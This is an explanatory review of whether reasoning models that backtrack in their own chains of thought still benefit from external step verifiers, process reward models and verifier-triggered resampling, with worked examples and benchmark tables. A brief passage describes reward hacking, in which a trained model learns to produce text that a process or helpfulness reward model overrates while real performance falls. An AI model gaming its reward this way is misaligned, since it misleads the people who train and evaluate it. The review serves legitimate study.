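# Do reasoning models that backtrack on their own still need external step verifiers and resampling?

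## Backtracking inside a chain of thought and resampling from outside it

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. On a hard mathematics problem the chain can run to thousands of words, and some of its steps will be wrong. The model can backtrack within the chain by writing that an earlier step may be wrong, dropping it and trying another route. An external system can also correct the chain by resampling. A separate checker reads the steps and rejects a bad one, and a controlling program deletes that step and has the model write it again. The external method is older. Reasoning models now often backtrack on their own, which raises the question of whether they still need external checking and resampling.

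A reasoning trace is the text of a chain of thought, and most work on the subject treats it as a sequence of steps. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) write a trace as y₁, …, yₙ, where each yᵢ is one step, and call the first few steps a prefix. The model samples each new step from a probability distribution that depends on the problem and the prefix, so two runs on the same problem can diverge at any step.

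What counts as one step is a matter of convention. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained their model to put each step on its own line. In *interwhen*, Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) mark boundaries at blank lines, calls to outside tools and phrases such as "But wait". Such phrases suggest that real traces are untidy. In their survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe a typical trace in which the model defines the problem, breaks it down, and repeatedly reworks its solution before settling on an answer.

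### Training that grades only the answer

Much of this behavior comes from outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a whole trace only by whether its final answer is correct. In the version that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) popularized, the current model samples a group of traces for each training problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0 (many recipes add a little for correct formatting). Each trace's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two traces out of four are correct, those two get +1 and the others get −1. The update makes the text of the correct traces more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely, and the process repeats.

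This procedure does not grade individual steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) use the same algorithm to train a verifier, and they point out that every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response receives the same advantage. So a trace that makes a sign error, catches it and ends on the right answer gets +1 for the error as well as for the correction. A trace with nine sound steps and a slip in the tenth gets −1 for all ten. The learner has access to the whole trace but, according to *The Critical Horizon* (2026), lacks a label for each step's correctness. If a model trained this way learns to backtrack, it is because traces that backtracked ended in right answers more often. OpenAI similarly says that its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes.

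### One problem, two recoveries

Lightman and colleagues show their human labelers a small algebra problem. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? Suppose a model starts as follows (the slip is an invention for the sake of the example):

1. Call the numerator x. The denominator is 3x − 7, so x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
2. Cross-multiplying gives 5x = 2(3x − 7).
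3. Expanding the right side gives 5x = 6x + 14.

Step 3 has the wrong sign, since 2 times −7 is −14. The correct numerator is 14.

In the first run, nobody intervenes. In step 4, the model solves the faulty equation and gets x = −14. In step 5, it substitutes that number into the fraction and gets −14/−49, or 2/7, instead of the required 2/5. The model writes "wait", returns to the expansion in step 3, redoes it as 5x = 6x − 14 in step 6, and gets x = 14 in step 7. This is in-context backtracking, in which the model abandons a step or approach within its own trace and tries another while the abandoned text stays in context. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines backtracking as a jump from one state of the reasoning to an earlier one. Inside a trace, though, the model goes back only in meaning, because it keeps adding new tokens after the faulty step.

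Step 5 on its own would not count as backtracking. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verification, which checks an intermediate result, from backtracking, which revises an approach after an error. The instructions for classifying steps in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) likewise count a step as backtracking only if it reverses course. Reflection is a broader term for any text in which a model re-examines what it has already written, whether or not anything changes. The reflection here is corrective because it turns a wrong candidate answer into a right one. If the model had substituted 14, found that it worked and carried on, that would also have been a reflection, but not a corrective one.

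The second run adds a step verifier, which is anything outside the generating process that judges an intermediate step. For this problem, a few lines of code would be enough to substitute x = 0 into the right-hand sides of steps 2 and 3 and get different values, −14 and +14. *LogicTrack* (2026) uses a formal logic solver, and a second language model can also be the verifier. Much of the research concerns the process reward model (PRM), which is trained to score each step for correctness or promise. Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM on steps that people had marked as positive, negative or neutral. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) stresses that a PRM makes a prediction about a step rather than checking it as a program does.

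Verifier-triggered resampling discards text from the step a verifier rejects onward and generates again from the prefix before it. Suppose a PRM gives the three steps 0.97, 0.95 and 0.12, and the cut-off is 0.8, the value that *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) chose for one PRM after trying several. The controlling program deletes step 3 because its score is below the cut-off, then gives the model the problem with only steps 1 and 2 and asks for the next step again. The new step 3 is 5x = 6x − 14, which scores 0.96, and step 4 gives x = 14.

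A new draw may repeat the old mistake. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) address this in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They generate the original trace at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely continuation. After the cut, they redraw the faulty step at temperature 1, which allows more variety, drawing up to eight times until they get a different step. They then return to temperature 0 for the remaining steps.

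The literature uses "backtracking" in different senses. Tyen and colleagues use it for their cut-and-redraw method, while *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses it for occasionally erasing generated tokens. Both differ from what a reasoning model does when it writes "wait". A related term, rollback, means returning either generation or an agent's environment, such as the files or database a model has been editing, to an earlier saved point.

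### What the retry knows and what it costs

In the first run, the model that made the error also had to detect it, and did so through a check it happened to run. In the second run, a separate verifier scores every step, whether or not the generating model expresses doubt. This separation could help because of what researchers call the self-correction blind spot, the failure to correct an error in one's own output that one would correct in someone else's. But the verifier can also make mistakes, either by accepting a wrong step or by rejecting a correct one, which is called a false alarm.

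The two runs also leave the model with different text to work from. Wolf and colleagues contrast search procedures that remove failed branches from the context with reasoning models that keep the full history of their attempts. That history may contain useful information. In their idealized account, each time a reflection identifies a step as wrong, the model's score for that step after that prefix drops by a fixed amount η, which multiplies its odds by e^(−η). If the sign error and the correct expansion start out equally likely and η = 1, one such reflection cuts the chance of repeating the error from 50% to about 27%. A plain redraw from the clean prefix includes no record of the failure, so the chance stays at 50% on every attempt, and three draws will all be wrong one time in eight. Gandhi and colleagues similarly criticize external search because it typically explores without information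 about earlier attempts and so repeats itself.

But the kept text could also make the same error more likely in the next attempt, since the model conditions on that text too. Some systems therefore delete the bad step and keep only a note about it. *LogicTrack* prompts the model again with the verified prefix and a short account of what failed. Bhat and colleagues likewise discard text and resume with the verifier's feedback.

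The first run took seven steps and no verifier calls. The second took five steps, including the deleted one, and five scores. A PRM can score steps as they are written because, as *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) explains, it computes each score from the prefix alone. One could instead wait for the finished solution, which the PRM of Lightman and colleagues scores in a single pass. The example would then need six steps and two passes, since step 4 would have to be written twice.

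Token counts understate how much computation long traces need. A language model's attention mechanism relates each new token to all the earlier ones, so its computation grows with the square of the trace's length, as Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) stress in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*. One trace of 8,000 tokens therefore takes about four times as much attention computation as four separate traces of 2,000.

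### Noticing, locating and repairing

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) divides recovery from an error into detection, localization and correction. A system can be good at one of these and poor at another. In the first run, the model detected an error because 2/7 did not match 2/5, but the mismatch did not show which of steps 1 to 4 was wrong. If the model had attributed the error to step 4, it would have kept 5x = 6x + 14, solved it again and got the same answer, −14.

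The goal is to find the earliest wrong step, which is called first-error localization. If step 3 is wrong, step 4 can follow from it logically and still be false, so whether step 4 is "correct" has no clear answer. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) deals with this by labeling prefixes instead of isolated steps, so once a prefix contains an error, every extension of it counts as erroneous. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) call a prefix clean if it contains no incorrect reasoning. Cutting one step too early discards a correct step but leaves a clean prefix, while cutting one step too late leaves the error in place for the model to build on.

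Under the labeling rule of *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, the whole first run from step 3 onward is erroneous, even though it ends at 14. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* instead treats a PRM's score as the probability that the final answer will be correct given the prefix so far. The two readings roughly agree for a generator that never recovers from a mistake, but if the generator catches this sort of slip nine times in ten, the false step 3 should score near 0 on the first reading and about 0.9 on the second. Fan and colleagues make the general point that a step can be incorrect even when a correct answer is reachable from it. A verifier that accepts step 3 may therefore be judging the step wrongly while predicting the final outcome quite well.

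Repairing an error is often the easy part. Samanta and colleagues observe that resampling from a correct prefix requires only the abilities that went into the first attempt. That holds for a slip in arithmetic, but if the model misunderstands the problem, more samples from the same distribution may never produce the step it needs.

One system need not do all three jobs. In the loop that Samanta and colleagues built, a check on the final answer detects that something is wrong, and this check can come from the model itself or from an answer key. The model then reads its own trace and identifies the first wrong step, and an outside program cuts the trace there and resamples. The loop stops when the answer passes, when the model can find no error in a trace that the check has rejected, or when it runs out of rounds. Experiments can also separate the jobs. In one set of tests, Tyen and colleagues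 gave their model the true location of the mistake, so those tests measured whether it could repair a mistake, not whether it would have noticed one.

### Choosing among complete answers

The usual baselines are two simpler methods, majority voting and best-of-n, which sample complete answers rather than cutting a trace partway through. Majority voting returns the most common answer and needs no verifier. If five attempts at the fraction problem give 14, −14, 14, 7 and 14, it returns 14. Best-of-n keeps whichever of n answers a scorer or checker ranks highest. Lightman and colleagues used their PRM this way, multiplying the step scores to get one score per solution. With the invented scores above, the product for the first three steps is about 0.11 with the sign error (0.97 × 0.95 × 0.12) and about 0.88 without it.

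So a step verifier can be useful even where resampling from the middle of a trace is not, and evidence against one is not necessarily evidence against the other.

### What "obsolete" could mean

The claim that self-backtracking has made step verifiers and resampling obsolete could mean that adding them to a reasoning model does not help it solve more problems. It could also mean that any accuracy they add could be matched by spending the same computation on a longer trace or a majority vote over a few more samples.

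A third meaning concerns guarantees. Someone who has to act on a single output may want an assurance that doesn't rest on the model's own judgment, even if the model is usually right. Bhat and colleagues argue that guaranteeing each individual case requires a check when the model runs, and that training alone cannot provide this guarantee. Their system either returns an answer that its verifiers accept or, after five failed corrections, returns no solution. This assurance covers only the rules that the verifiers encode, and it depends on how accurately the system reads the trace. Still, a model that is right 99 times in 100 does not provide it, because nothing identifies which answer is wrong.

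For a given model, task and budget, we therefore need to ask whether an external step verifier with resampling still raises accuracy, whether it raises accuracy more than using the same computation elsewhere would, and whether anyone needs a check that is independent of the model.

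## The view that trained backtracking makes step verifiers unnecessary

The case for dropping step verifiers rests on two findings from 2025. DeepSeek trained a model that backtracks in its reasoning without grading any intermediate step. A team based mostly at Huawei then found that reasoning models of this kind locate errors in written solutions better than PRMs trained for that job. On this view, training has already taught the model to judge its own steps, so a less accurate external verifier can only add noise.

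### Backtracking without graded steps

The *DeepSeek-R1* report describes two main models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Its training used the outcome rewards described earlier, and its prompt specified only that the reasoning come before the answer. DeepSeek-R1 was trained on thousands of readable example traces before reinforcement learning.

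On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in the traces, and their frequency rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and rose sharply after step 8,000. In one trace from partway through training, the model squared both sides of √(a − √(a + x)) = x twice, reached a fourth-degree polynomial, wrote "wait" three times and started again from the original equation.

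However, DeepSeek doubled the maximum trace length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and both accuracy and length jumped. The late surge in "wait" may be partly due to the higher limit. Counting words also cannot distinguish reflections that correct an error from those that don't.

DeepSeek argues that models that don't backtrack cannot make up for it by sampling more. Majority voting over 64 samples raised the score of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not write long chains of thought, from 9.3% to 13.4% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% with one sample. DeepSeek's explanation is that a model that backtracks can build on its earlier attempts, whereas independent samples do not build on one another. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from backtracking.

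### Why DeepSeek rejected process reward models

DeepSeek tried PRMs early in the project and lists three problems with them. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. They are also hard to label as right or wrong, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Finally, a PRM encourages reward hacking, in which the model learns to write text that the PRM scores too highly. Retraining the PRM to counter this takes more computation and complicates the pipeline.

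The report illustrates reward hacking with a different scorer, a reward model for helpfulness. The reward kept rising during training while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell.

The first two problems apply wherever someone uses a PRM. Reward hacking is mainly a problem in training, where thousands of updates push the model toward outputs the PRM scores highly. When a finished model answers a question, its weights are fixed and it cannot learn to exploit the PRM's errors, although picking the top-scoring answer out of many can still select one the PRM overrates. DeepSeek grants that PRMs are good at reranking answers and can assist guided search, but says these benefits were small compared with the computation a PRM added to large-scale training. DeepSeek's report is therefore weak evidence against using a PRM to check a finished model's reasoning.

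Nor did DeepSeek do without verification. The report stresses that R1-Zero's success depended on a reliable check of final answers during training.

### Where the habit comes from

Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that the model already produces sometimes, so some backtracking has to come from earlier training. DeepSeek discloses that its base model was trained on many web pages with answers written by OpenAI models, and on a significant volume of reasoning traces. To test whether this data is necessary, DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version. Large gains evidently do not require copied reasoning traces, though the scores do not show how often the model backtracked.

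*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from Essential AI, looks for reflection before any reinforcement learning. The researchers gave 40 checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of the open OLMo-2 models problems from six datasets, each with a faulty chain of thought followed by "Wait,", and let the models continue. They found at least one case of reflection in 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and dataset when the faulty reasoning came from another source, and in 154 when it was the model's own. Accuracy on these tasks rose with pre-training compute, with an average correlation of 0.76 between accuracy and the logarithm of compute.

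The results suggest that the model has some ability to recover from errors before reinforcement learning, which may then teach it to write "wait" unprompted. However, one case per combination is a weak requirement, and the researchers supplied the "Wait,". The lower count for the model's own errors is hard to interpret because that test kept only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had answered wrongly.

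Developers can also teach backtracking directly. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned small models on artificial traces containing a fixed number of wrong turns and recoveries, then applied reinforcement learning. The best number of backtracks depended on the puzzle. In Countdown, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 38.9% after training on traces without backtracks, 69.7% with one backtrack and 32.4% with three. On Arc 1D, which asks for the rule that transforms a row of colored cells, training without backtracks worked best. On Sudoku, the same model scored 14.4% with none, 28.9% with five and 0% with either one or ten. The newer Qwen3.5-2B also scored higher on Countdown with one backtrack (47.6%) than with none (35.2%).

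In these experiments, reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning stage gave mostly linear traces with no backtracking, which casts some doubt on the idea that outcome rewards produce backtracking by themselves. On Sudoku, the reward stayed at 0.1, the credit for correct formatting alone. The models were small, but the same failure would occur in any model that never reaches a right answer, because outcome rewards would have nothing to reinforce.

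### Reasoning models as judges

Most of the evidence for an internal judge comes from one benchmark, *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It collects 3,400 step-by-step solutions to problems ranging from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions. The judge must name the earliest wrong step or declare the whole solution correct. Mathematicians with doctoral-level expertise labeled the solutions, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% on which no three of up to five labelers agreed.

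Let a be the share of flawed solutions in which the judge locates the error at exactly the right step, and b the share of correct solutions the judge accepts. The score is F1 = 2ab/(a + b), which is low if either share is low. One PRM accepted 95% of the correct solutions in the hardest subset, Omni-MATH, but located only 4% of the errors, so its F1 was 7.7.

The labels also showed that grading only final answers can miss wrong steps. Among solutions that reached the right answer, 3.5% in the grade-school subset and 51.8% in Omni-MATH contained a wrong step. Outcome rewards would reinforce all of these flawed solutions, which Zheng and colleagues present as a limitation of training with them.

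In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) prompted reasoning models to act as judges on this benchmark. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 83.5 F1 across the four subsets, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, averaged 83.7. The best of the ten trained PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, reached 78.3, although it has more than twice as many parameters as QwQ-32B. Seven of the ten scored below 60. OpenAI's o1-mini, included for reference, scored 87.9.

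The advantage disappears in small models. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 53.0, while the Qwen PRM of the same size scored 73.5. The comparison also does not account for compute, since a reasoning model, unlike a conventional PRM, writes a chain of thought before its verdict.

Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base with reinforcement learning to see whether judging improves during training, rewarding it only for solving mathematics problems. Its ProcessBench scores rose along with its problem-solving accuracy. On the two easier subsets, judging improved sharply in the first 80 training steps, faster than problem-solving did. Judging improved even though the training used no step labels, as the idea of an internal judge predicts. Some of the early rise could still come from the base model learning to give its verdict in the requested format.

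The team also compared how well each model judged problems it could and could not solve itself. Calculated from the team's counts, DeepSeek-R1's judging accuracy was 82% on problems it could solve and 69% on those it could not. For QwQ-32B, the figures were 83% and 72%. Accuracy fell much further for Qwen2.5-32B, which is not a reasoning model, from 73% to 31%. The team takes the correlation as evidence that solving and judging are intrinsically linked, but harder problems would produce the same pattern by making both tasks harder. Either way, the reasoning models still judged fairly well on problems they could not solve, but they were less reliable on these problems, where they most need correction.

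In another test, the models received their own solutions as a reference while judging. The ordinary Qwen model's average F1 rose from 45.1 to 58.8 (the mean of its four subset scores; the paper's table gives 63.9), while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 83.5 to 81.1. The paper's interpretation is that reinforcement learning had already given DeepSeek-R1 what the reference solutions gave the ordinary model.

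### Reranking finished answers

Feng and colleagues next tested whether a PRM helps a reasoning model choose among its own answers. They sampled up to 64 solutions for each problem in AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a Chinese olympiad, CNMO 2024, and compared three methods. The first took a majority vote. The second used the 72-billion-parameter PRM for best-of-n, scoring each solution by its weakest step. In the third, which they call Self-PRM, the reasoning model scored its own finished solutions. The three middle columns give accuracy in percent with 8, 16, 32 and 64 samples.

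| Model and contest | Majority voting | 72B PRM | Self-PRM | At least one of 64 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2024 | 80.0 / 83.3 / 86.7 / 86.7 | 83.3 / 83.3 / 86.7 / 86.7 | 83.3 / 86.7 / 90.0 / 90.0 | 93.3 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 76.7 / 76.7 / 76.7 / 76.7 | 73.3 / 73.3 / 76.7 / 76.7 | 76.7 / 80.0 / 80.0 / 80.0 | 93.3 |
| QwQ-32B, CNMO 2024 | 83.3 / 83.3 / 83.3 / 83.3 | 76.7 / 83.3 / 83.3 / 83.3 | 83.3 / 88.9 / 88.9 / 83.3 | 94.4 |
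| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 80.0 / 83.3 / 86.7 / 86.7 | 83.3 / 83.3 / 86.7 / 86.7 | 83.3 / 86.7 / 86.7 / 86.7 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 76.7 / 76.7 / 76.7 / 76.7 | 76.7 / 76.7 / 76.7 / 76.7 | 76.7 / 76.7 / 83.3 / 83.3 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, CNMO 2024 | 77.8 / 83.3 / 83.3 / 83.3 | 77.8 / 77.8 / 77.8 / 83.3 | 77.8 / 83.3 / 83.3 / 83.3 | 88.9 |

The PRM beats the vote in 2 of the 24 comparisons, loses in 5 and ties in 17. Each year's AIME set has 30 problems, so a difference of 3.3 points is a single problem. (The CNMO scores imply 18 problems, so the single 76.7 in those rows is impossible and probably a misprint.) The differences are too small to show that the PRM does harm, but they show no visible benefit either. A better judge could have helped, because at least one of the 64 samples was correct for 28 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, while the vote and the PRM each got only 23 right.

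Self-PRM beats the vote in 13 comparisons, usually by one problem, and never loses. On the hardest problems, though, it barely separates right answers from wrong ones. Its reported precision there, the share of accepted solutions that are correct, is below 10%. On one CNMO problem, QwQ-32B accepted 55 of its 64 solutions, of which 2 were correct. Across the 12 hard problems listed for that model, it accepted 174 solutions and 6 were correct, or 3.4%. Accepting solutions at random would have done nearly as well, since 2.3% of all its samples on those problems were correct.

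DeepSeek-R1 was more selective. On its own list of hard problems, 18% of the solutions it accepted were correct, compared with 12% of all samples. But it also rejected correct solutions. On one AIME 2025 problem it solved in 34 of 64 attempts, it accepted only two solutions, one of which was wrong.

### Why a weaker outside judge might add noise

A verifier's usefulness depends on how often the generator is wrong. On Omni-MATH, the 72B PRM located 64.8% of the errors and raised a false alarm on 21.2% of the correct solutions. If those rates held for any generator, then with 50 correct solutions out of 100, the PRM would locate about 32 errors and raise about 11 false alarms. With 90 correct, it would locate about 6 errors and raise about 19 false alarms, so most of its alarms would be false.

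There are also reasons to expect PRMs to do worse on reasoning traces than on tidy solutions. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that current PRMs often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) points out that PRMs typically treat everything after an error as wrong, so they miss recoveries, and longer traces contain more of them. In the earlier algebra example, scoring the whole trace by its weakest step would ignore the successful correction. Feng and colleagues used this weakest-step rule, so if their PRM read the full traces, the rule may partly explain its poor performance.

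*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) derives a more literal internal judge by comparing a model trained by reinforcement learning with a reference model. The comparison gives an estimate of how good each of an agent's actions is, with no further training. The paper proposes using this estimate to guide sampling or to monitor deployed agents. That would remove the need for a separately trained PRM, but something outside the model's own text would still have to compute the estimate and act on it.

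### Why reranking does not settle the question of retries

Reranking can only choose among solutions that already exist. If all 64 samples contain the same sign error, no ranking will help, but cutting each trace before the error gives the model another chance to write the step correctly. A reranker that wrongly rejects a solution may also throw away the only correct one, while a retry system that wrongly rejects a step makes the model write it again. A strong model will usually get the step right again, so the main effect is that it uses extra tokens.

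Retries also demand more of the verifier because it has to find where to cut the trace, while a reranker only needs to put good solutions above bad ones. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) says that distinguishing right final answers from wrong ones and detecting errors in the process are different properties that need to be measured separately. Feng and colleagues tested reranking and error location, but not retries triggered by a verifier partway through a trace.

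The ProcessBench scores have a similar limitation. A high score shows that a model can find errors when asked, but not that it does so while writing its own solution. The benchmark tells the judge to look for errors in a finished solution from one of twelve Qwen and Llama models, and these solutions average five to nine steps. A reasoning model at work has no such instruction and must find the error in its own unfinished text, which may run to thousands of tokens. The self-correction blind spot suggests that this is harder.

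Self-PRM calls the model again after the trace is complete, so it counts as a check from outside the generating process. Its small gains over majority voting are weak evidence that the model doesn't use all its judging ability while reasoning. Self-PRM is therefore better evidence against training a separate PRM than against checking from outside.

Resampling also still helps. DeepSeek reports that majority voting raised DeepSeek-R1's score on AIME 2024 from 79.8% to 86.7%, and acknowledges that the model sometimes gets stuck in incorrect lines of reasoning.

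### Newer models

The reasoning models that Feng and colleagues tested date from early 2025 or before, and later work updates only parts of their comparison. *Believe Your Model* (2026) tests Qwen3 models in thinking mode, using confidence scores rather than a PRM. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B averaged 62.2% on a single attempt. It reached 66.8% with best-of-n, 73.0% with majority voting, and 76.5% with a vote weighted by confidence. Scores that work poorly for picking a single answer can evidently still improve a vote, but Feng and colleagues did not try weighting votes by PRM scores.

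PRMs still help some non-reasoning models. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) tested a new PRM on solutions from Llama-3.1-8B and a Qwen base model. Averaged across several logic benchmarks, the PRM beat majority voting over eight samples. This fits Feng and colleagues' suggestion that PRMs are more useful for weaker generators.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compared PRMs on ProcessBench and found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, from the family Feng and colleagues used, was still the strongest overall. *LSR-Ben* (2026) compares PRMs with newer general models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.5, but turns off their thinking by default, so it does not test the ability in question. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement among different models can outperform PRMs, which would replace one outside check with another. Feng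 and colleagues' direct evidence that a PRM adds nothing to majority voting comes from two reasoning models and 78 contest problems.

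## The view that an outside step verifier is still needed

The case for an outside verifier is that a model rereading its own trace still has whatever flaw produced the mistake. If it has learned a false rule for expanding brackets, it will use that rule to write step 3 and probably again to check it. This argument doesn't depend on reranking finished answers, where Feng and colleagues found that a PRM adds almost nothing for a reasoning model.

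An example with invented numbers shows how much it could matter if a checker shares the generator's misconceptions. Suppose a generator gets 5% of its steps wrong and a checker misses 20% of those errors. If the checker is equally likely to miss any kind of error, 1% of all steps end up wrong and unnoticed, and a second independent check reduces that to 0.2%. But suppose half of the errors come from a misconception that the checker shares, so it misses all of those. Then 3% of steps are wrong and unnoticed after one check and 2.6% after a second, and more rereading can't bring that below 2.5%.

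Independence is a matter of degree, though, and making the verifier a separate program doesn't guarantee it. In the earlier algebra example, the model caught its own sign error by substituting the answer into the fraction, which uses different operations from the faulty expansion. Conversely, an outside verifier can inherit the generator's mistakes. In the training data for *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Llama-3.1-8B wrote the traces and the larger Llama-3.1-70B labeled the steps. If both models make the same mistake, the larger one would label it as correct reasoning, and a PRM trained on those labels would learn it.

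### Exact and learned verifiers

The argument is much stronger for exact verifiers, such as logic solvers, proof checkers and programs that test a calculation. These apply fixed rules, so a misconception in the generator cannot change the result of what they test. But as with the system of Bhat and colleagues, the assurance covers only the encoded rules and depends on an accurate reading of the trace. If the generator translates its own prose for a solver, it can carry its misunderstanding into the translation, and the solver will then confirm the algebra of an equation that misstates the problem.

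In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate how many generator calls a perfect verifier could save. Their simplest case is a generator that writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, when the only acceptable output is a string of D zeros. On average, drawing whole strings until one passes takes 2^D · D calls, while checking each digit as it appears takes 2D. For 20 digits, that is about 21 million calls compared with 40.

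However, a perfect verifier in this sense has to determine whether a prefix can still be completed to an acceptable output, which takes more than checking that its steps are correct. A proof checker can confirm that every line follows from earlier ones without determining whether those lines bring the proof closer to completion. Botta and colleagues also use the knapsack problem, which asks for a selection from a list of numbers that adds up to a given total. Adding up a finished selection is easy, but finding one is computationally hard, and so is deciding whether a partial selection can still reach the total. In practice, an exact step checker can keep errors out of a trace but not dead ends. Steering away from dead ends takes an estimate of how likely a partial trace is to succeed, which many PRMs provide.

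### The resampling loop

Most systems that resample from a verifier's verdict follow some version of this procedure:

1. Choose a cut-off score c, a number of steps B to go back, and a limit Q on retries.
2. Let the generator write one more step. A step may be a token, a line of code or a paragraph of reasoning.
3. Have the verifier score the prefix that ends with the new step.
4. If the score is at least c, keep the step. Return the trace if it is complete, and otherwise go back to 2.
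5. If the score is below c and retries remain, delete the last B steps, subtract one from Q and go back to 2.
6. If no retries remain, either finish the trace without further checks or return no answer.

Botta and colleagues work with single tokens. When the retries run out, they finish the text without checks, whereas the system of Bhat and colleagues returns no solution. After erasing B tokens, Botta and colleagues fill those positions with the generator's most likely tokens, then resume random sampling. They started from random samples and suspected that unusual prefixes were leading the generator into error. Tyen and colleagues instead raised the temperature for the redraw, which makes sense because their original text was already the model's most likely output.

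### How far to go back

Their main experiment supports that suspicion. The team trained a small transformer from scratch on strings of 32 correctly nested round and square brackets, with square ones rare. They then had it complete openings with many square brackets and collected 441 incorrect completions. They cut each one just before the first wrong bracket, leaving only error-free text, and had the model continue from there. Only 33.1% of the resulting strings were valid.

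| Tokens removed before continuing | Share of valid completions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.331 |
| 1 | 0.366 |
| 2 | 0.438 |
| 4 | 0.591 |
| 8 | 0.790 |

So finding the first error exactly may not be enough. A prefix can be free of errors and still be a bad place to restart, because similar prefixes were rare in the generator's training data. Going back further gives the generator a chance to reach a position more like those in its training data.

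Some of the gain may come from the setup. The openings filled 25 to 31 of the 32 positions, so removing eight tokens probably erased part of the opening and let the model replace awkward text with easier text of its own, whereas a model answering a real question cannot rewrite the question.

In this test, the researchers decided where to backtrack. They then trained a verifier, a single linear layer on the generator's internal activations, to decide instead. With one retry of four tokens it reached 0.500, a little below the 0.591 from the forced backtrack. With four retries of six tokens it reached 0.921. But the verifier had been trained on the same mistakes, so the 10,000 new openings the team tried afterwards are the fairer test. On those, four retries of four tokens cut failures by about a quarter, from 240 to about 179.

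This verifier complicates the argument from independence, since all its information came from the generator. The generator's activations evidently contained signs of the error that its own sampling did not use, and a little training on labeled mistakes was enough to detect them. A check can therefore help without being independent. More training might also teach the generator to use the same information by itself.

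The team repeated the experiment with CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter programming model, asking it for test cases for a simple Python function. With ordinary sampling, 66.0% of the requested test cases were correct and distinct, compared with 71.4% with the verifier. Replacing the verifier's scores with random numbers gave 66.3%, so the extra retries alone made almost no difference. The size of the gain is uncertain because the standard error on the ordinary result was 4.2 points. Neither generator was a reasoning model, so neither experiment tests whether the loop still helps a model that backtracks on its own.

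### What false alarms cost

If 5% of steps are wrong, a 20-step trace contains one wrong step on average. A verifier that catches 80% of wrong steps and flags 5% of correct ones would raise, on average, 0.8 true alarms and 19 × 0.05 = 0.95 false alarms per trace. If every alarm triggers a rollback, about 54% of rollbacks would discard correct work.

The harm from false alarms depends on what a rollback involves. They hardly matter if the verifier checks each step as the model writes it, a rejection deletes only that step, and every redraw is again wrong 5% of the time. A step that passes is then wrong with probability (0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.95), or about 1.1%. The chance of a trace without any errors rises from 36% to 80%, and the model has to write about 22 steps instead of 20.

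These conditions are favorable, though. If the model misunderstands the problem, it may write the same wrong step every time, and each retry gives the verifier another chance to miss it. With three retries, a verifier that independently misses the error 20% of the time on each check will accept it in 59% of cases. Also, if the verifier checks only finished traces, a false alarm at a random point discards about ten good steps instead of one.

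Longer traces make the problem worse. At the same rates, a 200-step trace produces 9.5 false alarms, which would use up four retries long before the end. Botta and colleagues found that with four retries it was better to reject a prefix only when the verifier estimated less than a 10% chance that the prefix was correct. With the usual cut-off of 50%, the share of correct and distinct test cases fell from 71.4% to 67.6%.

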